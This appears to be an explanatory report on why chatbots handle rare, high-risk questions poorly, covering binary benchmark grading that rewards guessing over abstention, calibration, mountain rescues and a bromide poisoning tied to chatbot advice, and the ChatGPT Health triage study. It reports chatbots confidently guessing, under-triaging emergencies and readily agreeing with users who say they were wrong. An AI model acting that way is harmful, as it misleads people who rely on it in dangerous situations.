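# Why general-purpose chatbots handle rare, high-risk questions poorly

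## What makes a question rare and high-risk for a chatbot?

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, is a computer program that replies to written messages on any subject. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users, who sent it 18 billion messages a week. Most messages concern ordinary matters, such as an email to rewrite or a recipe, where a poor reply does little harm. A small number concern a child who is struggling to breathe, or how to get down a mountain in fading light. A chatbot can get these wrong in the same fluent, assured prose it uses for everything else, and the person asking often cannot check the reply.

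### How developers make a chatbot

Every general-purpose chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes a string of text and returns a probability for each possible next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, each very roughly three-quarters of an English word.) The function has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant.

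Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers train it on sample questions paired with ideal answers. They also reward its good replies, using either a second model that grades quality or, where a question has a known answer, an automatic check. They usually add safety training so that the model avoids certain kinds of harmful replies.

Developers test chatbots with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and with comparisons in which people choose between two replies to the same message. Most benchmarks use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know."

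### Hallucination, guessing and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

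Each of those dates was also a confident guess, an answer given without a warning even though the model was unlikely to be right. Unlike a hallucination, which is false by definition, a confident guess is sometimes correct, and a reader who sees only the reply can't tell a lucky guess from a date the model had learned.

Instead of guessing, a chatbot can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because it lacks knowledge or information. A chatbot that asks for a patient's age before answering is abstaining temporarily. Abstention is different from refusing on policy grounds, as when a model may decline to explain how to make a poison even though its training text describes the process in full.

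Figures from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, show how much the distinction between a wrong answer and an abstention matters. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Binary grading puts o4-mini ahead by two points, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

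Whether a model abstains at the right moments depends on calibration, the match between its confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A model is well calibrated at 80% confidence if 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. A perfectly calibrated model can still be inaccurate, for example if it reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets only 60% of them right.

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of *c*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). That value is the confidence threshold, above which answering is better than abstaining. The threshold is 50% if a wrong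 answer loses as much as a right one gains, and 90% if it loses nine times as much. Binary grading sets *c* at zero, so any guess with some chance of success beats an abstention, which is a large part of why models guess.

### Rarity is not danger

A question is high-risk when acting on a wrong answer could seriously harm someone. This doesn't depend on how rare the question is. A model needs more confidence to answer a high-risk question, but if the question is also rare, the model can usually justify less.

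A high-risk question need not be rare. Stroke is dangerous, but textbooks, public health campaigns and countless web pages describe its signs, so they appear many times in a model's training data. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family attributed it to fatigue, an example of under-triage, which means judging a medical case less urgent than it is. ChatGPT's reply warned of a hypertensive crisis and a possible stroke, a blood-pressure reading supported the daughter's fears, and the mother went to hospital. This is a single success chosen by OpenAI, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives or misses such warnings.

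Some questions are rare but harmless. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three wrong titles, which did no harm beyond some embarrassment. A question about an obscure mountain trail is both rare and high-risk, because there may be only two trip reports online and a walker who takes the wrong gully can die. Advice matters on famous peaks too. Novices had to be rescued from Mount Shasta in California after relying heavily on Gemini, although the lead ranger told Jefferson Public Radio (*Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue*, 2026) that AI was not totally to blame.

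### Three kinds of rarity

When researchers call a question rare, they usually mean that its subject seldom appears in the training text. A few subjects appear constantly on the web, while a great many appear seldom and make up the long tail. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on question answering, classifies a question as long-tail if the number of times its subject occurs is at or below a chosen threshold.

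The rule is easy to apply but rather crude. Somebody has to choose τ, and the count covers the whole subject, while the user may need one particular fact about it. A much-photographed mountain can have a descent that hardly anyone has written up. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the field and finds no agreed definition. It treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and sorts the tail by language, culture, specialised field and time. Time is a particular problem for anyone planning a trip. If a flood destroyed a footbridge last week, the training text won't mention the damage, however much depends on knowing about it. A chatbot that can search the web may find the news if somebody has posted it.

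*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that leading models increasingly give the same standard answers to common factual questions, which leaves less difference between them to measure. For that reason, it draws its test from facts with little exposure.

A question can be rare among users even when the training text covers its subject well. Much has been written about stroke, but most people will ask about one in progress at most once in their lives. Last night's election result is the opposite case, because many people ask about it and the training text doesn't include it. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up about 77% of ChatGPT conversations. By OpenAI's count, healthcare accounts for a little over 5% of messages, which still means more than 40 million people a day. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev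 and colleagues, 2026) classified over 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. General information was the most common request, at over 40% of conversations, and nearly one in five dealt with personal symptoms or conditions.

Personal health questions seem to be the riskiest. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their full histories. Health made up 7.7% of the conversations. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated 8–12% of the general health conversations as high-risk, compared with 33–48% of those about symptoms or managing a condition. Symptom and condition questions together made up only 2–3% of everything these users asked. The ratings come from a model, not clinicians, the users were paid crowdworkers, and nobody observed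 what happened to their health. The categories are also too broad to isolate emergencies, because a blocked nose and crushing chest pain both count as symptoms.

The rare questions that are hardest to spot combine common facts. Plenty of text covers fasting and stomach ulcers separately, but advice on fasting that suits a healthy adult can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer, so the model has to bring the two together. An outlier scenario is a case like this, which differs from the common pattern in a way that changes the right answer. There could be many such scenarios, because a thousand well-documented conditions, drugs and circumstances make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. Most of these combinations will not change the right answer, but no collection of text covers more than a fraction of them.

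Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have some evidence that such combinations matter in practice. They took 5,657 of the health conversations and had the judge rescore each reply using a profile of what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. The share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer did. The increase was largest for fitness advice, at 26 to 30 points, although it had been among the safest-looking categories. The profile held what a chatbot could have known about the user, but the model that wrote the original reply may not have been given the earlier conversations.

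These kinds of rarity lead to different failures. If the training text contains nothing about a trail, the model lacks knowledge of it. If the model can explain both ulcers and fasting correctly but still recommends a fast to someone with an ulcer, it has misapplied its knowledge, and more text about ulcers might not help. In either case, the model can also leave its uncertainty unexpressed, giving no warning that its answer is likely to be wrong even though its internal probabilities may reflect this.

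### How a good average hides the harm

An invented example shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to the harm a chatbot's errors cause. Suppose users ask a chatbot 10,000 questions. Of these, 9,900 are common, and it answers 98% of them correctly, making 198 errors. The other 100 are rare and dangerous, and it answers 60% of them correctly, making 40 errors. Its overall accuracy is 97.6%. If each error on a common question causes 1 unit of harm and each error on a rare one causes 100, the common errors account for 198 units and the rare ones for 4,000. Errors on 1% of the questions therefore cause about 95% of the harm.

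The factor of 100 is arbitrary, but even at a factor of 10 the rare questions still cause about two-thirds of the harm. Their share would also be large if the chatbot answered 98% of them correctly, as it does with common questions. At a factor of 100, its two errors on rare questions would cause 200 units of harm, slightly more than the 198 units from all the common errors.

The same invented numbers illustrate what happens when a developer tries to improve the chatbot. The last row assumes that an abstention is a loss of 10 units for the user, because being told to look elsewhere is a significant setback in an emergency.

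| Invented scenario | Overall accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 97.6% | 4,198 |
| Accuracy on common questions rises from 98% to 99% | 98.6% | 4,099 |
| Accuracy on rare questions rises from 60% to 80% | 97.8% | 2,198 |
| Chatbot abstains on all 100 rare questions | 97.0% | 1,198 |

A developer who looks only at the accuracy column would choose the change that removes about 2% of the harm and reject abstention, which removes over 70%. Overall accuracy can hide serious failures in real tests too. Badhe and colleagues describe how a medical imaging system with high overall accuracy can consistently miss a rare but aggressive cancer. This problem is called hidden stratification, and the remedy is to report results separately for the groups that matter.

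### Three separate claims

The complaint that chatbots handle rare, high-risk questions poorly contains three claims, and they need separate evidence.

One claim about training is that pretraining, post-training and developers' benchmarks all favour common cases. Even if this is true, it could do little damage, because developers can put deliberate effort into emergencies, and there is plenty of text about an emergency like stroke for models to learn from.

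Showing that chatbots perform worse on questions that are both rare and dangerous requires a comparison with other questions. A high failure rate on emergencies is weak evidence if the same model fails just as often on routine cases in the same test, and a poor score on obscure trivia doesn't show how a model handles dangerous questions.

Another claim is that models guess instead of abstaining when they lack the knowledge to answer rare, high-risk questions. To test this, researchers would have to count abstentions separately from errors, as OpenAI did with SimpleQA, and use questions where a wrong answer could injure someone. A model that answered few of those questions correctly and abstained on the rest would not be guessing, though it would be of little use in an emergency.

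## What has happened when people acted on chatbot advice in dangerous settings?

Four incidents dominate news coverage of dangerous chatbot advice: three mountain rescues between July and October 2026, and a poisoning that doctors described in 2025. They show that people act on chatbot advice where a mistake can kill them. Whether the advice caused the trouble is harder to establish, because the public accounts don't include the conversations. Most of what is known about the chatbots' replies therefore comes from the users' memories, usually relayed by a rescuer, a doctor or a reporter.

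### Mount Shasta, August 2026

On Saturday 29 August, three 20-year-old novices set out to climb Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in northern California. They took the Clear Creek route and camped at 8,400 feet. They later told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for the route and what to pack. According to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), the sheriff's office called this a "critical misstep" and said Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the climbers also told rangers Gemini had recommended simple carbohydrates over fats, which "take too long to digest".

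The Forest Service timeline in FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* shows that many other things went wrong. The three left camp at 3 a.m. on Sunday with food and water for an eight-hour climb. Ten hours later, at about 1 p.m., they had reached only 11,000 feet, with more than half of the height still to gain. Rangers advise turning back at noon. The climbers discussed giving up but carried on. At 12,800 feet, one party told them to turn round and another encouraged them to continue. They reached the summit at about 7 p.m. and started down as it got dark.

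Then the phone they were using to navigate died. They strayed into Mud Creek Canyon, one of them fell and hurt his knee, and they spent the night at about 11,000 feet without enough food, water or warm clothing. Rangers reached them the next morning. Several attempts to lift them out by helicopter failed because of strong winds, so they walked down with the rangers.

Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, was less critical of Gemini than the sheriff's office was. He told Jefferson Public Radio that the information "wasn't terrible" and that the climbers had poor mountain sense and made bad decisions. They had also used YouTube and a phone app.

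Complex reports that the eight-hour figure was Gemini's estimate. If so, Gemini underestimated the time by a factor of two, which left the climbers short of food and water. The estimate would also have made the 3 a.m. start look safe, because eight hours later is 11 a.m., an hour before the turnaround time. But if the climbers supplied the figure, the packing advice may have been reasonable for the trip they described, and Gemini's failure was to accept an unrealistic plan from novices. Only the prompts could show which happened. Neither version explains why the three kept climbing at 1 p.m., when they could see from their watches that the estimate was wrong.

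Clear Creek was a defensible choice of route. The sheriff's office said that it is not a technical mountaineering route, but that people have died there after getting lost and wandering into more dangerous terrain, such as Mud Creek canyon. A good plan for novices would have included a warning about the canyon, but nobody has reported whether Gemini's did.

### Crown Mountain, October 2026

On 3 October a 16-year-old set out alone from Grouse Mountain, near Vancouver, British Columbia, to climb neighbouring Crown Mountain, a rough hike of seven to eight hours. He ended up on a ledge beneath an almost vertical wall on Widowmaker Arete, a climb that normally requires ropes, and phoned for help. A helicopter could not hover beside him without its rotor hitting the rock, so North Shore Rescue volunteers landed above him, went down on ropes and moved him to a spot where the helicopter could pick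 him up.

Early coverage blamed Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. Haro's *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* (2026), published four days after the rescue, reports that the boy asked Claude for a route at the top of Grouse and that the reply sent him off course. NDTV's *16-Year-Old Hiker Rescued After AI-Planned Route Leaves Him Stranded On Cliff* reports that Paul Markey, who managed the search, also said Claude had directed the boy onto the difficult route.

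Two days later, Haro's *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (2026) gave the teenager's side. He said he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack, and had turned onto an unmarked route by accident.

Claude has a larger role in other interviews. Infobae's *Un adolescente de 16 años usó IA para planear una excursión* (2026), drawing on the teenager's interview with the Canadian broadcaster CBC, reports that Claude suggested going up a couloir, a steep mountain gully. 24 Канал's *ИИ привел 16-летнего туриста на опасную скалу*, drawing on his interview with the *New York Times*, reports that he thought he was in Crown Couloir but was actually on the Widowmaker. He had been up Crown before by a different route, and trained at an indoor climbing wall four or five times a week.

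These accounts are consistent if Claude suggested the couloir and the boy then missed it, in which case the chatbot did not send him to the ledge. It may still have given poor advice, because Crown Couloir is a hard route, he found no clear markers on the way to it, and he was alone. A transcript would show whether Claude mentioned any of this and whether he had told it he was going by himself. He called the wrong turn his own mistake but said he would not plan routes with AI again.

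Popular Science reports that Markey advised other hikers to use dedicated apps such as AllTrails, CalTopo and Gaia GPS. Such apps are probably still safer than a chatbot, but the teenager had used AllTrails and still ended up on the Widowmaker. In 2023, North Shore Rescue dealt with a similar problem, with no chatbot involved, when its volunteers reached a hiker stranded on nearby Mount Fromme. Fox News' *Hiker saved from Canada's Mount Fromme* reports that he may have been following a trail that appeared on Google Maps but did not exist, and that crews had rescued another hiker in the same area that September after what looked like the same error.

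### The Tatras, July 2026

The evidence against the chatbot is stronger in a case from the Tatras, the mountains on the border between Poland and Slovakia. On 4 July two Lithuanian hikers phoned TOPR, the Polish volunteer mountain rescue service, from climbing terrain on the north side of a peak called Świnica. They were unable to go up or down. According to TOPR's log, quoted in naTemat's *Zapytali AI o skrót w Tatrach. Musiał lecieć po nich śmigłowiec*, they had asked ChatGPT for a shorter way to the Valley of the Five Polish Lakes, and it had pointed them to a passage called Świnicka Ławka. A helicopter crew lifted them off unhurt.

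In this case, the reported advice named the dangerous place itself. A rescue service recorded the advice, though presumably from what the hikers said. Journalists then checked the route. According to Мой ГОРОД's *Туристы доверились ChatGPT и потерялись в горах*, Świnicka Ławka is a real ledge that climbers use to cross the face or to leave it at the end of a climb. Texts for climbers describe it as relatively easy, which is true for people with ropes and experience. The journalists think ChatGPT probably combined hiking and climbing sources. If they are right, the model had information about the ledge but gave hikers a description that holds only for climbers.

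The journalists also asked the chatbot to assess its advice, and it replied that it should not have sent the hikers that way. This reply adds little evidence, because the model presumably had no access to the hikers' conversation and chatbots readily agree with users who suggest that they were wrong.

How much the hikers told ChatGPT about themselves is unknown, and it could matter a good deal. Landymore's *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger* describes an earlier rescue near Vancouver, in 2025, of two people who had planned with ChatGPT and Google Maps and walked into spring snow on Unnecessary Mountain in flat-soled trainers. The leader of the local rescue team tried ChatGPT afterward and found that a well-framed question produced a much better answer. But novices are unlikely to ask about snow if it hasn't occurred to them that there might be any. Stephen Hui, who writes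 hiking guidebooks, also tried ChatGPT and told reporters that its directions were decent for popular trails but poor for obscure ones, and that it did poorly on current conditions.

*Wklepali trasę w telefon i ruszyli w góry* (WP Turystyka, 2026) describes a small test of this kind that its reporter ran in November 2026, with the advantage that she saw the chatbot's reply herself. She asked Gemini for a day's walk on the Slovak side of the Tatras. It produced a detailed schedule covering 14 to 15 km and five to six hours' walking, with stops at a lake and a mountain hut, a place for lunch and a packing list. The schedule also allowed for seasonal trail closures and a maintenance break on the cable cars.

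The walking times, however, suited summer. The paths were covered in snow and ice, and the Slovak rescue service rated conditions as bad. The reporter, who knew the area in every season, would have allowed almost eight hours without stops. Gemini had suggested leaving at 8 a.m., and the sun set before 4 p.m., so a walker who trusted the schedule could have finished well after dark. Gemini had considered the season for the closures and cable cars, but apparently not for how fast a person can walk on ice. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a plan can be dangerous even when most of its details are right.

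### The man who ate bromide

The poisoning is better documented medically than the rescues because the patient's doctors published a report on it, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 5 August 2025). Bromism, now rare, is poisoning by bromide, a chemical relative of the chloride in table salt. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, and in the early twentieth century bromism caused nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

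A 60-year-old man worried that table salt might harm him and wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he believed bromide could replace it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that he bought sodium bromide online and ate it instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him under a psychiatric order. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He stayed in hospital for three weeks.

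His doctors never saw the conversation. Judging by the dates, they thought he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both long since replaced. When they asked version 3.5 a similar question, its reply included bromide and gave no specific health warning. It is therefore plausible that ChatGPT gave the man the idea, though it may not have told him to eat bromide. Bromide can replace chloride in other uses, such as cleaning, and the doctors thought the suggestion probably referred to one of those, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*.

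If the man asked only what could replace chloride, the answer was chemically correct, but the chatbot failed to find out what he wanted it for. If he said that he wanted to change his diet, the answer was dangerous. Either way, he also contributed to the outcome, as he had studied nutrition at college and regarded the diet as an experiment. When Live Science asked about the case, OpenAI pointed to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition.

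Newer chatbots seem to do better on this question. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), Illingworth put it to four chatbots, and none made the mistake, although he found fault with what they left out. The result is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because the story of the man who ate bromide had been in the news for over a year and the models may have encountered it in training or in a web search. Testing whether chatbots have become better at spotting this kind of danger would require asking about an equally harmful substitution that never made the news.

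### Cognitive surrender

Chris Flathmann, who studies human-centred computing at Clemson University, attributes people's willingness to follow such advice to "cognitive surrender". He told Mother Jones (2026) that people who work with an AI system can become so absorbed in it that they stop thinking critically. They then find it hard to start again, especially under stress in the wilderness. On an unfamiliar subject, they also lack the expertise to tell when a fluent answer is wrong. Flathmann says a social media video may inspire someone to climb a mountain, while a chatbot tends to supply instructions and encouragement as well.

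The Shasta climbers described themselves in much the same way, saying afterwards, "We relied too much on AI rather than our own critical thinking." But they still used some judgment of their own. At 11,000 feet they debated whether to turn back, and they heard opposite opinions from two other parties before choosing to go on. Climbers were continuing too late in the day long before chatbots existed, and people who have just been rescued may welcome an explanation that puts some of the blame elsewhere.

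The idea fits the other cases less well. The Crown Mountain teenager compared several sources over three days, and the man who ate bromide was pursuing his own theory. But the Polish reporter's test supports what Flathmann says about expertise, since she caught the error in Gemini's schedule only because she knew the mountains in November. To test the rest of his account, researchers could give the same faulty plan to two similar groups of novices, tell one group it came from a chatbot and the other that it came from a guidebook, and compare how many in each group notice the fault.

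### What the rescue figures can show

Rescue figures for 2026 from Mount Shasta and Wyoming show no clear rise, though one might be expected if chatbots were sending large numbers of people into danger. Meyers, whose office on Mount Shasta handles about a dozen rescues a year, told Mother Jones that 2026 looked like an average year. Search-and-rescue teams in Wyoming had received 312 calls so far in 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. Over roughly the past year, the share of visitors to Wyoming's Grand Teton National Park who said they used AI for travel information rose from zero to 26%. Mountain Rescue England and Wales had reported a historic surge in call-outs before any of the 2026 cases, as Landymore notes, but it blamed social media and bad navigation apps.

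The Wyoming comparison is between part of a year and whole years. If the count ran to the middle of October, which is a guess, the same pace would produce about 395 calls by the end of December, fewer than in 2025 but more than in 2024. Calls rose by nearly a quarter between 2024 and 2025, so it is hard to conclude much from a fall in one year, and weather and visitor numbers also affect the total. The Grand Teton figure covers all kinds of travel information, so it includes people who asked a chatbot about hotels and stayed on the road.

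Mount Shasta has too few rescues for even a large effect to be clear from the total. Suppose a quarter of its climbers used chatbots and doing so doubled their risk of needing rescue. The expected number of rescues would rise from 12 a year to 15, but chance alone often moves a count that size by three or four. An average year could therefore occur whether chatbots did serious harm, did none, or prevented some accidents.

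A count of rescues that involve a chatbot does not show whether chatbots make climbers less safe. If a quarter of climbers use one and it has no effect on their safety, about three of every twelve rescued parties will still have used one. Meyers knew of one such rescue on Shasta in 2026 and two lesser incidents. In one, a woman camped where it was forbidden because, she said, ChatGPT had told her she could. In the other, a man had an AI-made map that put prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. RMF24's *Dwoje turystów utknęło w Tatrach. Przewodniczką była... sztuczna inteligencja* reports that TOPR's rescuers in the Tatras went out 25 times on the day they collected the Lithuanians. The call-outs it describes from that busy period include fainting, exhaustion and injured limbs, and it mentions a chatbot in only one.

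Such counts could also be too low, because rescuers learn about a chatbot only if they ask or the hiker mentions it. News coverage, by contrast, makes the problem look bigger than it is. The Crown Mountain story spread across Canada and the United States because of Claude, while a teenager who misread a paper map would have been local news at most. No one reports on the walker who asked a chatbot about a ridge, read that it was beyond a beginner and stayed at home. Estimating the risk fairly would require comparing people who used chatbots with similarly experienced people who did not, on the same routes and in the same conditions. No one appears to have collected those figures. Controlled tests avoid some of these problems, because the researchers choose the question and keep the reply.

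## How do chatbots perform in controlled tests of emergencies and hazards?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, ChatGPT's section for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it on invented patients. The team's paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reported that the chatbot under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The figure is correct, but it is based on only two medical conditions, and later tests show that such results depend heavily on how the chatbot has to answer.

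### The ChatGPT Health study

The team wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs, for a total of 60 short written cases, or vignettes. The team then varied four details in each vignette: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion of the symptoms. Two options for each detail give 16 combinations, which the study calls "conditions" (variations in wording, not diseases). ChatGPT Health therefore answered 960 messages in all.

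ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency in response to each message. Three physicians had set the correct levels from clinical guidelines, accepting only one level for half the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half. The results below are for the vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 35.2% |
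| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health did worst on the least and most urgent cases. It told many people with trivial complaints to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

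Those 64 responses were about two patients, one having an asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that develops when someone with diabetes has too little insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 15 of 16 responses when it had only his symptoms, and in 13 of 16 when it also had test results. For the ketoacidosis patient, it made no errors when it had only symptoms, but five in 16 responses when it also had test results, which were abnormal but not extreme. In one of those responses it called the patient's potassium and creatinine levels "reassuring". The numbers are small, but the test results seem to have made the advice for this patient worse.

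After a reviewer asked about the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining these four conditions with the original two lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health would miss a real emergency, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), which *Nature Medicine* published with the study, a reviewer also objected that 960 responses overstate the amount of testing, since most changes of wording hardly affected the advice.

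The advice did shift more often when patients mentioned somebody else's opinion. Some patients mentioned a false reassurance, such as a friend who had said it was nothing serious, and others a false alarm. On vignettes with two acceptable levels, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with these remarks and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without them. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. That figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

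Only 21 of the 40 shifts made the advice less urgent, although Ramaswamy and colleagues' abstract presents the result as the effect of family or friends playing down the symptoms. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the levels the physicians accepted. On vignettes with a single correct level, the effect was not significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that a reassuring friend makes ChatGPT Health miss an emergency it would otherwise catch, though it is good evidence that a remark can change the advice in a borderline case. Race, sex and trouble getting care had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

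ChatGPT Health also failed to consistently show a safeguard, a banner that links to a crisis line. For one patient who described suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his own account. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message also listed normal blood tests, which have no bearing on his suicide risk. The triage advice was the same in both versions. The team then added cases, for a total of seven patients with two versions each, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

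### How a response can describe the danger and advise waiting

ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest that missing knowledge was not the main problem. It told the asthma patient that his carbon dioxide was "mildly elevated, an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then said the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure", noted that he was "still speaking in full sentences", and advised him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

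Even if each of those statements is true, the patient needs help before his breathing fails. The response treats the absence of respiratory failure as a reason to wait, judging him by his current condition rather than where it is heading. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers their carbon dioxide, so even a slight rise can mean they are tiring. His inhaler has also failed to help after four uses.

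In cases of ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health named the condition correctly but called it early or mild, and sometimes recommended care outside hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard any ketoacidosis as an emergency. They think the model confused it with high blood sugar, which people with diabetes often manage at home.

This may also explain why the textbook emergencies went well. Once a model has identified a stroke, the right advice follows, because almost every text about stroke says to call an ambulance. Asthma is harder because most flare-ups don't need an emergency department, so the model has to identify the details that make this one an emergency. If so, the model misapplied what it had learned. Its explanations can't prove this, because they may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

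The responses gave little sign of doubt either. The prompt asked for a confidence figure, and the *Peer Review File* reports an average of 79.3% for correct responses and 76.1% for wrong ones. Among responses to the same vignette, higher confidence did not predict a correct answer.

### OpenAI's objection and the re-tests

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argued that it designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, and that it had so far released the product to only a limited number of users. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* gives a far larger number of users, which appears to be OpenAI's count of everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

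The objection has some merit, because the prompt required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients leave things out, so a chatbot should do better in a test with complete, orderly information than it would with real patients.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they worked, so they gave the 60 vignettes to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used four formats and one wording of each vignette, with no remark from a friend. The table shows how often the six models together under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis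 vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, under the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The 17% is not directly comparable with the original 52%, because the 52% covers all 16 wordings. On the same single wording of the four vignettes, ChatGPT Health had made one error in four, or 25%.

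The models scored much worse when they answered in prose, and much of the drop came from the way the answers were scored. Two other language models graded each prose answer by assigning it to one of the four levels. Every answer they counted as an error had been rated C, which means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. But the typical answer on ketoacidosis told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the graders rated this advice C. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of prose answers similarly depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report.

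A same-day plan is far safer than permission to wait two days, but it still leaves the last step to the patient. The patient may be ill, alone and without ketone strips, and must then remember that being unable to check ketones is itself a reason to seek care.

The asthma patient described by symptoms alone was difficult for the six models in every format. They sent him to the emergency department in at most 4 of 12 responses. The doctor who reviewed the material for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought other answers were also defensible for this patient. If that doctor is right, most of the errors in the original study are open to dispute. But the doctor is also a co-author of the critique, and the three physicians in the original study had agreed on the opposite view. Their paper says no experienced clinician would delay in these cases.

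Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran all 16 original wordings of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 responses on asthma and 9 of 16 on ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health had done so in 1 of 16 on asthma and all 16 on ketoacidosis. A model's results on one emergency evidently don't reliably predict its results on another, or how a different model will do.

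An earlier version of their paper claimed that natural conversation largely solves the problem. They withdrew that claim because, across all 60 vignettes, prose answers to patient-style messages scored 78.7%, slightly below the 81.8% for the original prompt. Their study also doesn't fully test OpenAI's argument, since no patient ever answered the models' questions. They call a test with scripted replies to those questions the most important missing experiment.

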